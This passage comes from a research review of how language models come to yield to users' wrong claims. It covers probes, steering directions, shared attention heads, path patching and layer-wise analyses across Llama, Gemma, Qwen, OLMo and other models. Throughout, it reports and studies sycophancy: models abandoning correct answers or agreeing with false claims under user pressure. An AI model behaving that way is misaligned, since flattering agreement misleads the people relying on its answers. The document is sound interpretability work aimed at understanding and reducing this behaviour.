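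The change has two possible interpretations. The chat model might still represent "Sydney" as wrong, but in a different form when a user has asked for it. Or the user's claim might change what the model treats as true. In that case, an ordinary truth probe should stop classifying the answer as false. Some updating would be reasonable, since the users in this experiment claimed relevant doctorates.

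A probe trained on all the example types together could still separate sycophantic answers from honest ones in the 70B chat model. However, it might be detecting a conflict with the model's earlier preference rather than a current belief that the answer is false.

The finding is also less robust outside the Llama family. In Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, the drop appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

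Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along the sycophancy direction on factual questions. This reduced the model's preference for correct answers more than steering along the general truth direction did. The questions involved no pressure from a user, so the sycophancy direction also affects ordinary answers. The effects averaged only a few hundredths of a unit of log-probability, so we can infer little from them about the circuits involved.

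### The direction between yielding and resisting

Gupta and colleagues looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will follow a misleading cue. They called a prompt "flipped" if the model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cued option with it, and "resisted" if the model answered correctly both times. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two groups, scaled to length 1:

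$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}} \rVert}$$

Each $\mu$ is the average of the activations at the last prompt token, with all the layers joined into one vector. When the cue was a user's suggested answer, a direction calculated from the other datasets predicted flips on a held-out dataset with an average AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88, depending on the chat model.

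Subtracting the direction restored the correct answer on 7 to 20% of flipped prompts across the five chat models, averaged over cue types. Subtracting a random direction restored it on fewer than 5%. The researchers chose the intervention strength so that the models kept at least 90% of the answers they had already defended. Accuracy on prompts without a cue stayed between 94 and 98%.

The direction clearly has some causal influence, though most of the errors remained. But it may not represent yielding as distinct from doubt. Models flip more often on questions where their lead is small, so the average flipped prompt probably also differs from the average resisted one in confidence. Subtracting the direction might recover some answers just by enlarging the lead. Matching flipped and resisted prompts by lead before calculating the direction would help separate yielding from doubt.

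Gupta and colleagues used the chat models' labels for the base models, which had too few flips of their own. The average cosine between the base and chat directions was only 0.04 to 0.10 in four of the five families, and 0.19 in Qwen2.5. This suggests that post-training changed something before the final step, which turns the model's representation of a prompt into an answer. If the base and chat models had represented every prompt identically and differed only in that step, the shared labels would have given the same direction in both.

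Such a low cosine doesn't prove that there is a new mechanism, because a direction estimated from a weak signal contains a lot of noise, which lowers its cosine with anything else. If the true signal has length 1 and the noise has length 3 at right angles to it, a true cosine of 0.30 would appear as about 0.09. The researchers found a weak signal in base activations, so we should expect some of this reduction.

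Even directions from the same model can differ considerably. In Llama's chat version, directions for the same cue had an average cosine of 0.47 when calculated from different datasets. Using a different method, Yang and colleagues got cosines of 0.89 to 0.96 between sycophancy directions from two sets of opinion questions in the same checkpoint.

Directions with a low cosine similarity can also have similar effects. In Llama's chat version, directions for different types of cue had an average cosine similarity of 0.07. But when Gupta and colleagues applied the direction for one type of cue to errors caused by another, it corrected 21.9% of them on average, compared with 29.2% for the direction of the cue that caused the errors and 0.8% for a random direction.

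### Do base models really resist suggestions?

Gupta and colleagues report that four of their five base models almost never follow a cue. But Yao and colleagues found that base models change their answers more often than their chat versions when a user's suggestion comes before the question, and De Marez and colleagues found the same on average across 23 pairs of models. All three studies counted only questions that the model answered correctly without pressure, so that filter alone can't explain why their results conflict.

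Part of the contrast comes from using counts instead of rates. Gupta and colleagues compared numbers of flips, but four of the base models had far fewer eligible prompts than their chat versions. We can use their published counts to calculate rates for a user's suggested answer, the cue closest to yielding, if we count as eligible the prompts on which the model either flipped or resisted.

| Model | Eligible prompts, base | Flip rate, base | Eligible prompts, chat | Flip rate, chat |
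|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 412 | 0.5% | 2,648 | 33.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 660 | 1.8% | 2,998 | 14.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 225 | 8.4% | 2,217 | 36.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 638 | 7.2% | 2,117 | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,801 | 25.4% | 2,858 | 13.2% |

Using rates shrinks the contrast, especially for Mistral, but doesn't remove it. The small number of eligible prompts is a more serious problem. On MMLU questions, base Llama had 159 eligible prompts and its chat version had 971. But the same two models scored 64% and 67% on MMLU when Yao and colleagues tested them. If the base model had answered normally in the test by Gupta and colleagues, it should have had nearly as many eligible prompts as the chat model.

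One possible explanation is that the base models often gave the same letter whatever the question. A model that always answers A on four-option questions will be right about a quarter of the time. The researchers dropped prompts where the cue named the correct answer, so on the remaining questions that the model gets right, the cue always names B, C or D. The model answers A again and is counted as having resisted. It would have few eligible prompts and no flips without using the cue.

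The published counts contain a hint of this. On one small set of questions, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo-2 all have 81 resisted prompts and no flips. Four different models would be unlikely to match exactly if they were answering the questions based on their content. Gupta and colleagues also note that most of their base models rarely produced a usable answer letter when shown a misleading argument.

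The prompt format probably matters. Yao and colleagues ended every prompt with "Answer:", so that a letter was the natural next token, and confirmed that the model nearly always went on to write the letter with the highest probability. Gupta and colleagues instead asked for a single letter and compared the probabilities of the letters A to P at the end of the prompt. The chat template is a less likely cause, because when Yao and colleagues put base models into one but kept "Answer:" at the end, each suggestion's average push changed by at most 1.3 logits.

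Qwen2.5 supports this explanation. Its base version had 833 eligible MMLU prompts, compared with 1,000 for the chat version, so it seems to have been able to use the format. The base version also flipped more often than the chat version, the same pattern that Yao and colleagues found. Gupta and colleagues treat Qwen2.5 as an outlier, but it may be the only base model for which their test worked properly. However, its developers used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so it wasn't trained only on ordinary text. That could explain both why it could use the format and why it followed suggestions so often.

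For claims placed before the question, the results from Yao and colleagues are therefore a better guide to how base models behave. The format problem may also explain why the cue signal in base activations is weak. If a model isn't about to output an option at the last token, its activations there may contain little about the suggestion, even if the suggestion would affect its answer in another format. Repeating the analysis with "Answer:" at the end of the prompt would test this.

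Comparing post-trained checkpoints with each other is safer than comparing them with the base model, because post-trained models can follow the format. In OLMo-2, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, but some of that rise may only reflect learning how to answer. The directions after SFT had an average cosine of 0.83 with those in the final model and predicted flips on new datasets almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.755 compared with 0.759 for the final model. So in this lineage, DPO and the later reinforcement learning mostly kept a direction that SFT had already produced, though they could still have changed how far the activations moved along it.

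### A sycophancy direction early in pretraining

Other evidence suggests that models can represent sycophancy long before post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour from checkpoints throughout OLMo-3 7B's pretraining and tested whether each direction could steer later versions of the model.

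Base models don't reliably follow instructions about how to behave, so the researchers wrote prompts describing a fictional character, Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite, and the model continued the text. Another language model scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded those with low scores. The trait's direction was the average activation over the remaining text with the trait, minus the average over the remaining text with its opposite.

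To steer a model, they added this direction $v$ to the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model being steered, and $c$ sets the size of the addition as a fraction of that length. Activations grow or shrink during training, so scaling by $\bar{n}$ makes steering comparable between checkpoints.

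Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model couldn't write coherently enough for the method to work, so the representations may have formed earlier. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the directions at the end of pretraining, but directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. The main results were similar in Apertus 8B, although its earliest available checkpoint was 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

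Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits these traits from pretraining and adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. This is evidence that post-training doesn't have to create a representation of sycophancy from nothing, but it doesn't show that ordinary yielding involves that representation. A direction for writing about a sycophantic character could make a chat model more agreeable even if the model doesn't use that direction when it abandons its answer of Canberra. A more direct test would be to remove the early direction from the chat model and check whether the model yields less.

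The existence of a direction is also weak evidence of how readily a model acts on it. Some checkpoints rarely expressed a trait even when the prompt called for it, yet steering with their directions could have as strong an effect as steering with those from later checkpoints.

Preference training did seem to weaken the model's response to steering, since the sycophancy direction had a smaller effect after DPO than after SFT. The researchers interpret this as suppression of the trait. Their result may be compatible with the finding that the DPO stage of OLMo 3 7B more than doubled yielding to bare challenges, because they measured how much steering increased sycophancy, not how sycophantic the model was without it. If steering raised a model's score from 20 to 60 before DPO and from 50 to 70 afterwards, the effect would fall from 40 to 20 even though the unsteered model had become more sycophantic.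 The tests also differed, since one scored replies to neutral prompts and the other counted correct answers dropped under pressure.

### Whether a new direction means a new pathway

A direction describes a pattern in the activations, while a pathway is a set of components that produces an effect, and either can change without the other.

Suppose an attention head in the base model weakly carries the user's claim about Sydney to the position where the model answers. Post-training might reroute the claim by making the same head carry it ten times as strongly. A probe at the answer position could then find a yielding direction that was almost undetectable before, even though training had added no new component. Gupta and colleagues measured only the last position, so their results can't show whether the base model already represented the claim clearly at an earlier one.

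Conversely, a head that had no role in yielding before post-training might learn to write along the sycophancy direction that formed early in pretraining. The old direction would still steer the model, but the head would be part of a new compliance pathway. Finding the same direction before and after post-training is therefore weak evidence against a separate pathway.

The comparisons narrow the shared-change account. Post-training leaves the direction for plain facts largely intact, so any damage to the truth signal must affect its strength or occur only in certain situations, such as when a user has just made a claim. The results from Ying and colleagues are compatible with this narrower account. They are also compatible with a separate pathway that represents agreement in its own way, and with rerouting if the error signal survives in a form that ordinary truth probes miss.

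To find out which components are responsible, researchers could use the fact that the residual stream is a sum. The position of the final activation $h$ along a yielding direction $d$ is the total of what the starting representation $h_0$ and each component contribute:

$$h \cdot d = h_0 \cdot d + \sum_j o_j \cdot d$$

where $o_j$ is the output of component $j$. Comparing these contributions in an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it would show whether the same heads and MLP layers were writing more along the direction or whether others had taken over. If the same heads were responsible, the next step would be to check whether they also carried the model's confidence or its error signal.

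## Attention heads shared by error detection and agreement

Pandey bases the argument for rerouting on attention heads in twelve open models from five companies, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. On this view, post-training leaves the heads that carry the error signal in place but changes how the models use that signal.

### Two rankings of the same heads

Pandey split 400 trivia questions into halves so that the two tasks never used the same facts. In one task, a user proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct. In the other, the model read a plain statement that was either true or false. For each head, Pandey averaged the vectors that it added to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, first for wrong claims and then for right ones, and measured the distance between the two averages:

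$$\text{importance} = \lVert \bar{o}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{o}_{\text{right}} \rVert$$

Here $\bar{o}$ is the head's average output. A head would rank highly on the first task if its output changed a lot when the user proposed Sydney instead of Canberra.

In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 top-ranked heads were the same for both tasks. With 208 heads in the model, chance would produce about one match. Across the twelve models, the share of top heads common to both tasks ranged from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%. Some heads seem to rank highly on almost any task, since 5 of Gemma's top 15 still matched when Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that didn't involve judging correctness.

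Pandey calls the first list a sycophancy ranking, but it compares cases where the user is wrong with cases where the user is right, not replies that give in with replies that hold firm. A head could therefore rank first even in a model that never gives in. The overlap is good evidence that a model uses many of the same heads to detect a false claim whether or not a user endorses it, but it is weaker evidence about why the model then agrees.

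The ranking also measures how much a head's output changes, not how much that change affects the answer. In three of the smaller models, Pandey patched the heads one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the answer instead. By this measure, the two tasks shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the first method had found 21 of 32 shared.

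### Tracing the connections

Two tasks could share heads but use them differently, so Pandey used path patching to compare the connections between heads. While the model processed a wrong claim, Pandey replaced the signal along one connection with the signal from a right claim. Pandey measured the connection's effect by how far the output moved towards the model's response to the right claim.

In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections correlated at 0.993 between the two tasks. In Phi-4, the correlations were at least 0.988. Connections from the shared heads in Phi-4 restored 90 to 102% of the difference between wrong and right claims, while connections from other heads restored almost none. Pandey ran some form of this test on eight models, but in Llama-3.3-70B it covered only each head's direct effect on the output.

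These correlations are very high, but a few connections with large effects can produce a correlation near 1 even when the rest are unrelated. Pandey also gave the two tasks identical templates, which prevents differences in format from hiding a shared circuit but makes the tasks more alike.

In Gemma, the shared heads write along a direction that promotes words such as "neither" and "none" at one end and "yup" and "agreed" at the other, so the signal already resembles a verdict. The heads also attend to the same places, mostly punctuation and template words, whether the claim is wrong or right. Pandey infers that the information about correctness is already present there, which would mean the heads carry an error signal that earlier components computed.

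### Do the heads drive agreement or resist it?

When Pandey set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model's rate of agreement with wrong claims rose from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy on plain factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the circuit "controls deference, not knowledge", and also describes the heads as driving agreement.

The simplest reading of the Gemma result is that these heads counteract agreement by carrying the error signal to the point where the model's yes-or-no answer is determined. Without that signal, the model tends to answer yes. Silencing the heads did not reduce agreement, as it should have if they drove it. Path patching also fits this reading, because inserting the signal from a correct claim moved the output towards agreement.

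The effect varies across models. The table shows how far, in logits, the answer moved when Pandey silenced either the shared heads or random heads with output weights of the same size. Positive numbers indicate a shift towards agreement.

| Model | Shared heads | Matched random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
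| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |

In Mistral-7B, the shared heads mattered little more than the random ones. In Qwen3-8B, silencing them had the opposite effect and cut agreement with wrong claims from 100% to 39%. Pandey suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the model's initial balance between agreeing and disagreeing. That may be right, but then a head's rank doesn't show which way it pushes the answer.

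Zeroing is also an imprecise test of an error signal, because it removes the part of a head's output that is the same for every prompt. Replacing the outputs with their averages keeps that part, and it raised agreement in Llama-3.3-70B by only 3 points.

In another test, Pandey ablated all of a model's attention heads and then restored the shared heads one by one. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two heads brought agreement with wrong claims back to its normal level of 32%. In Phi-4, restoring a single head raised it from 1% to 41%. These increases may not mean that the heads drive agreement, because a model without attention can't relate the user's claim to the question. A head that raises agreement in that state may just be helping the model produce the word "yes".

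Measuring how often the model agrees with right claims, as well as wrong ones, would resolve much of this. Suppose Gemma normally agreed with 90% of right claims and 28% of wrong ones. If silencing the heads changed these rates to 82% and 81%, Gemma would no longer be distinguishing right claims from wrong ones, which would mean that the heads carried the error signal. If the rates changed to 99.5% and 81%, Gemma would still be distinguishing them almost as well as before but agreeing much more readily, which would mean that the heads set the threshold for acting on the error signal.

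### What the accuracy figures can show

Gemma's steady accuracy on plain statements is hard to explain. The silenced heads ranked highly for judging both plain statements and users' claims, and path patching found nearly the same connections in both tasks. If those heads were the only route from the error signal to the verdict, silencing them should have lowered accuracy towards 50%. Some other route must therefore be enough for plain statements, and it is unclear why that route doesn't also help when a user makes the claim.

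Pandey reports two more models whose accuracy held up under the same ablation. In Qwen2.5-32B it went from 68.5% to 67.5%, which supports the Gemma result. In Qwen3-8B it stayed at 50%, but this can't show whether the ablation spared the model's knowledge, because accuracy was at chance to begin with. Pandey built the factual task from matched true and false statements, so a model that gives the same answer every time scores 50%.

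Yet Qwen3-8B provides some of the best evidence that a model can register an error and agree anyway. It agreed with every wrong claim in Pandey's test set, but a probe trained on its activations still separated users' wrong claims from right ones well enough to transfer to plain statements, with an AUROC of 0.85. In most of the other models, the average error signal could come mainly from prompts on which the model disagreed with the user. Gemma-2-2B, for example, disagreed with 72% of wrong claims.

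The 50% accuracy complicates this as well. If Qwen3-8B also labeled every plain statement true, its agreement with users may have been a general tendency to answer yes rather than deference to them.

Agreement in these experiments also differs somewhat from yielding, because each test was a single message and the model had no earlier answer to give up. A model that judges only 69% of statements correctly probably agrees with some wrong claims because it doesn't know the answer.

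### Four comparisons before and after training

Pandey compared models before and after further training to find out whether the shared heads change along with the behaviour.

| Comparison | Agreement with wrong claims | Measure of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B | 39% to 3.5% | 57 to 51 of the top 72 heads |
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B | Rose to 3.6 times its earlier rate | Correlation of rankings, 0.846 to 0.848 |
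| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO against sycophancy | 28% to 2% | Probe transfer, 0.844 to 0.836 |
| Gemma-2-2B, DPO against sycophancy | 52% to 28% | Probe transfer, 0.674 to 0.648 |

Agreement changed a great deal, but the measures of attention-head sharing hardly changed. If preference training worked by damaging the error signal, we would expect both to change together. The results are evidence against this explanation, but they are consistent with either a separate pathway or rerouting.

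Another result from the Llama comparison does bear on that choice. Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.3 have the same base weights and differ only in post-training. In each model's residual stream, a direction separates wrong claims from right ones. When Pandey removed it, agreement with wrong claims rose by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1, to 49.5%, and by 27 points in Llama-3.3, to 30.5%.

Percentage points understate the difference between the two models because they started from different rates. In log-odds, the rise is about 0.4 for Llama-3.1 and 2.5 for Llama-3.3. The error signal seems to have had much more influence on the answer in the newer model, as we would expect if training had rerouted it. If Meta had only weakened a separate push towards agreement, removing the signal should have had a similar effect on both models.

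Removing the direction also shrinks the gap between the two models from 2.9 to 0.8 in log-odds, which suggests that about 70% of the improvement depends on the error signal. This estimate is rough because it uses the overall agreement rate to approximate the effect on each question. Pandey also didn't check whether removing the direction made the models worse at ordinary text. In Gemma-2-27B, the same intervention raised agreement from 10.5% to 100%, which could mean that the model had stopped evaluating the claims.

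Of the four, training made only Zephyr-7B agree more, so it comes closest to the usual complaint that preference training makes models too agreeable. Pandey calls the change from Mistral a DPO refresh, but Zephyr's developers applied SFT before DPO, so either stage could have caused the increase.

The measures of sharing in the Llama and Zephyr comparisons are also limited because they compare two tasks within one checkpoint. Llama-3.1 had 57 heads on both lists and Llama-3.3 had 51, but we can't tell from those counts how many of the 51 were among the 57. One would need to compare the lists between checkpoints to show that the same heads persisted.

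### DPO with a sham control

The DPO experiments give better control over the cause, because Pandey chose the training data. Each model was trained on 1,000 pairs of responses to trivia prompts. Half of the prompts made a false claim, and the preferred response corrected it. The other half made a true one, and the preferred response agreed, so a model couldn't do well by always disagreeing.

Pandey also trained a sham version of each model on the same prompts, labeling a random response in each pair as preferred, so that the sham models received as much training but had no consistent preference to learn. Their probe transfer changed by at most 0.002, compared with 0.008 for Mistral and 0.026 for Gemma after the real training. All of these changes are below 0.05, the threshold Pandey had set beforehand for a meaningful change.

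Probe transfer here means training a probe to separate users' wrong claims from right ones and testing it on plain statements. A steady score shows that the network still represents the two kinds of error similarly, but the signal may have weakened. For Gemma, Pandey measured transfer at layer 14, where it was already weak, although another of Pandey's tests reached 0.83 at layer 22.

Other measurements suggest that DPO changed how the signals interact. Before DPO, removing the direction for users' errors from Mistral slightly widened the gap between its responses to true and false statements. After DPO, the same removal narrowed the gap by 18%. Pandey interprets this as closer coupling between the two tasks. Removing the direction for plain false statements also reduced agreement with wrong users, by 14% before DPO and 22% afterwards. If that direction carried an error signal that helped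 the model resist agreeing with wrong users, removing it should have increased agreement.

Pandey trained these models to resist, so the experiments show that DPO can reduce yielding without disturbing the signal. Training that rewards concessions might work differently. Running the same experiment with the labels reversed would test more directly whether preference training creates yielding by rerouting.

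### How much rests on one base model

In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 7 of the top 15 heads were the same for both tasks, about ten times as many as chance would produce. Pandey treats this as evidence that the shared heads existed before any post-training, in which case preference training can't have created them. Pandey concludes that alignment strengthens an existing structure.

The overlap in Qwen2.5-1.5B is weak evidence for a claim about models in general. Qwen2.5-1.5B is the smallest model in the study, and its chat version had the weakest probe transfer, with an AUROC of 0.61. Like Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B was also trained partly on text that chat models wrote or filtered. Finding the same heads on the error-detection and agreement lists doesn't show that the base model uses them to resist a user. Repeating the ranking and the ablation in the base versions of Llama-3.1 and Mistral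 would test the claim properly.

### How heads can be shared while directions differ

Pandey also ranked heads on a third task, in which users gave opinions on contested questions with no factual answer. In five models, the top heads in the three rankings overlapped far more than chance would predict. In Gemma-2-2B the overlap was 51 times chance, though that was only 4 of the top 15 heads.

The direction for opinions, however, was almost at right angles to the one for factual errors, with a cosine similarity between −0.14 and 0.14. A head can be important on both tasks despite this because importance measures the length of the change in its output, not the direction. Suppose a wrong claim changes a head's output by (3, 0), and an unwelcome opinion changes it by (0, 3). The head's importance is 3 on both tasks, but the cosine between the changes is 0. If the second change were (−3, 0), the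 importance would still be 3, but the two changes would point in opposite directions.

Real heads write vectors with many more than two dimensions, so one head can carry many such signals. We therefore can't tell whether error detection and agreement use the same signal just from knowing that they use the same head.

Silencing the heads common to all three tasks had only small effects on agreement with opinions, and these went in opposite directions in different models, so Pandey doesn't claim that the heads play a consistent role in such agreement. But the result rules out that these heads simply write one universal truth signal.

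The directions for users' errors and plain false statements were closer but far from identical. Among the 20 most important heads, the average cosine similarity was 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.44 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.43 in Qwen3-8B, and in some models a few heads wrote in opposing directions on the two tasks. The most quoted results come from Gemma-2-2B, the model in which the two tasks look most alike.

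The number of shared heads could stay the same even if what they write changed, as with the stable nodes in the arithmetic circuits. To rule out a shared change, Pandey would also need to compare the direction each head writes in Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.3.

### Heads that attend to the user's doubt

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked a different question in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* and got a seemingly conflicting answer. They gave Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model dropped a correct answer from those in which it kept one.

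Probes on the residual stream and the MLP layers were highly accurate, reaching 99.6% and 97.3% in Gemma. Probes on single attention heads did well only for a small group of heads in the middle layers. The paper's examples include the model's second reply. If the probes read activations after that reply began, they may have detected its apologetic wording rather than a decision to yield.

Steering gives better evidence of causation. Genadi and colleagues pushed activations away from the yielding direction and counted how many correct answers the models still abandoned.

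| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP layers, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the selected heads worked best in both models. The effect was large in Llama, even compared with steering along a random direction, but modest in Gemma. On two other sets of questions, the same steering lowered yielding by 1 to 8 percentage points.

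In one example, a steered Gemma still apologises ("You are absolutely correct to question me!") but then repeats its correct answer. The model can evidently concede politely without changing its answer, so a study that measured yielding by tone would have wrongly counted this reply as yielding.

To find out what the heads respond to, the researchers compared the 32 heads with the most accurate probes and the 32 with the least accurate. While the model wrote its second reply, the first group attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the second spread its attention more evenly over the conversation. This is a correlation, and it is partly expected because a head that attends to the apology will contain information about whether the model apologized.

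Genadi and colleagues also compared the yielding direction with a truthful direction from earlier work. The cosine similarity between the two directions within each head averaged −0.22, and they shared about a third of their top 32 heads. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction made its first and second answers more accurate but did little to stop it from changing correct answers. The researchers conclude that truthfulness and resistance to deference depend on different mechanisms.

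Pandey attributes the limited overlap to differences in prompt format. A simpler explanation is that the two studies compared different things. Pandey contrasted users who were wrong with users who were right, so the resulting direction tracks errors. In the experiments by Genadi and colleagues, the user always doubted a correct answer. Their probes could detect only what differed between conversations where the model yielded and those where it held firm, so they would have missed an error signal that was equally strong in all of them. The same difference may help explain why Ying and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes transferred poorly to sycophantic answers.

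The two findings can therefore both be right. A model might use one set of heads to detect that the user is wrong and another, partly overlapping set to respond to the user's doubt. This would fit the separate-pathway account if preference training added the second set, and the rerouting account if training changed how the two signals compete. Genadi and colleagues tested only finished chat models, so their results can't show whether the heads that attend to doubt existed before post-training.

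A researcher could apply both contrasts to the same conversations by giving a model right and wrong objections, sorting the replies by whether the model changed its answer, and looking for heads that respond to the error, to the decision, or to both. Repeating this on an SFT checkpoint and the DPO model trained from it would show which heads' responses preference training had changed.

### Whether an error signal is confidence

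Even if an error signal survives preference training, the model's confidence might not. The error signal separates false claims from true ones, but confidence also varies within each group. For example, a model should be more confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia than about the capital of a country it has rarely read about. A signal of fixed size that appeared whenever a user was wrong would separate true and false claims perfectly but carry no information about how sure the model was.

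Pandey averages over all the wrong claims in a task, which removes the variation that would reveal confidence. One could recover it by testing, on wrong claims only, whether the strength of the error signal predicts the model's lead on each question. If it does, the next step would be to weaken the signal and measure both the push and the agreement rate.

Part of the shared signal also seems to concern evaluation in general. Pandey compared tasks in Llama-3.1-8B using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many recurring features. Of the 100 most important features for users' errors, 41 were also among the top 100 for plain false statements, but 24 were among the top 100 for judging whether film reviews were positive.

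Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge rather than whether its output is true. If that applies to Pandey's heads, their signal may track how well a claim matches what the model has memorized. It could be close to confidence for familiar facts, but it would fail to flag a misconception the model has memorized well.

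## Where in the network a correct answer is overridden

A user's claim may interact with the model's own answer in the heads that Pandey found to be involved in both error detection and agreement. Other researchers point to the late layers, attention in the middle layers, or a single MLP matrix. If the component responsible already had this role in the base model, preference training can't have created that role, though it may have strengthened it.

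### Reading the answer layer by layer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, used the logit lens to follow the answer through the network. This method applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if no layers remained. Doing so gives a set of logits for each layer.

The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", in which the named option was always wrong. At each layer, they scored how strongly the model favoured an option $x$:

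$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

Here $l_x$ is the option's logit, and $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest logits among the four options. If the logits for A to D are 1, 5, 2 and 3, B scores 1 and D scores 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the correct nor the suggested answer stood out in the first ten layers. The scores separated around layers 16 to 19. Without the opinion, the model came to favour the correct answer. When the opinion was included, it came to favour the suggested answer without ever strongly preferring the correct one. "Override" is therefore slightly misleading, since there is no sign that a correct answer forms first and is then replaced. However, the logit lens detects only information that the output step could already use, so the correct answer might be present in another form.

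Wang and colleagues then patched activations between the two runs. In Llama, they patched layer 32, the last layer. Activations from the run without the opinion lowered agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. But patching the last layer swaps in an almost finished answer, which would work wherever in the network the change had begun, so these results don't prove their claim that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

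Across seven models, agreement was on average 13.6% higher when a user stated a belief in the first person ("I believe") than when the prompt attributed it to someone else ("they believe"). First-person claims also changed the output distribution more in the final layers, but we would expect that from any sentence that changes more answers. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference.

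Three of the seven models (OPT, Pythia and Falcon) are pretrained models without instruction tuning, and all seven agreed with the user at least 46.6% of the time. These rates are weak evidence about yielding, because they include questions the model would have got wrong anyway. A model that is right 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly would pick the user's wrong option on 13% of questions without any pressure.

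### The claim arrives before the answer

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of each question to separate how a model reads the user's claim from how it chooses an answer. The first was the plain question, the second added a user's wrong opinion, and the third had no opinion but swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one. If the correct answer was originally D, both the opinion and the swap could change the model's output to B, but B was correct only after the swap.

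The researchers copied the last token's residual stream from the plain run into each of the other two, one layer at a time. They measured how much of the original preference for D over B came back:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the logit of D minus the logit of B, and "changed" refers to the run with the opinion or the swap. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17, so the model seems to retrieve its answer from that layer on. Patching the run with the opinion had an effect from around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the answer does, in a form that the logit lens doesn't reveal. This explains why Wang and colleagues, using the same model, saw the change only in later layers.

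A small group of attention heads before layer 17 carries the opinion. On questions selected because the model always yielded, patching four of these heads cut yielding from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this role was spread across more heads.

The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice, which later heads use to retrieve the answer. Chen and colleagues moved heads' outputs to an unrelated trivia question. The opinion heads' outputs raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as the later heads' outputs did. Eight of the ten most important opinion heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong option without using its words, and also when the user named it after the model had answered.

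Only four of the top ten heads were the same when the user gave a bare challenge, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Several of the heads specific to this challenge carried the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. Such a head takes the model's own answer as input, like the wrapper in the letter-counting experiment. Separate heads for the two kinds of pressure could also explain why DPO on Qwen responses made Tülu 3 yield more to bare challenges but less to named alternatives.

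### Attention in layers 14 to 18

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) found that the correct answer is overridden at a similar location in the network under a different kind of pressure. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions, each followed by three other language models' arguments for the same wrong answer. The arguments lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.764.

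Patching the last token's residual stream at layers 10 to 12 recovered none of that loss. Patching at layer 14 recovered 38% of it, at layer 16 about 87%, and from layer 18 onwards about 97%. The later layers could still attend to the other models' arguments, so a patch at layer 18 would have failed if those layers were still using them. The arguments must have had nearly all of their effect by layer 18.

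Restoring only the attention output at layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.547, while restoring only the MLP output changed it by −0.012. Results were similar at layer 14 and in Mistral-7B. In a further test on 50 science and calculation questions, with a single insistent user in place of the three models, the effect again built up mainly between layers 14 and 18.

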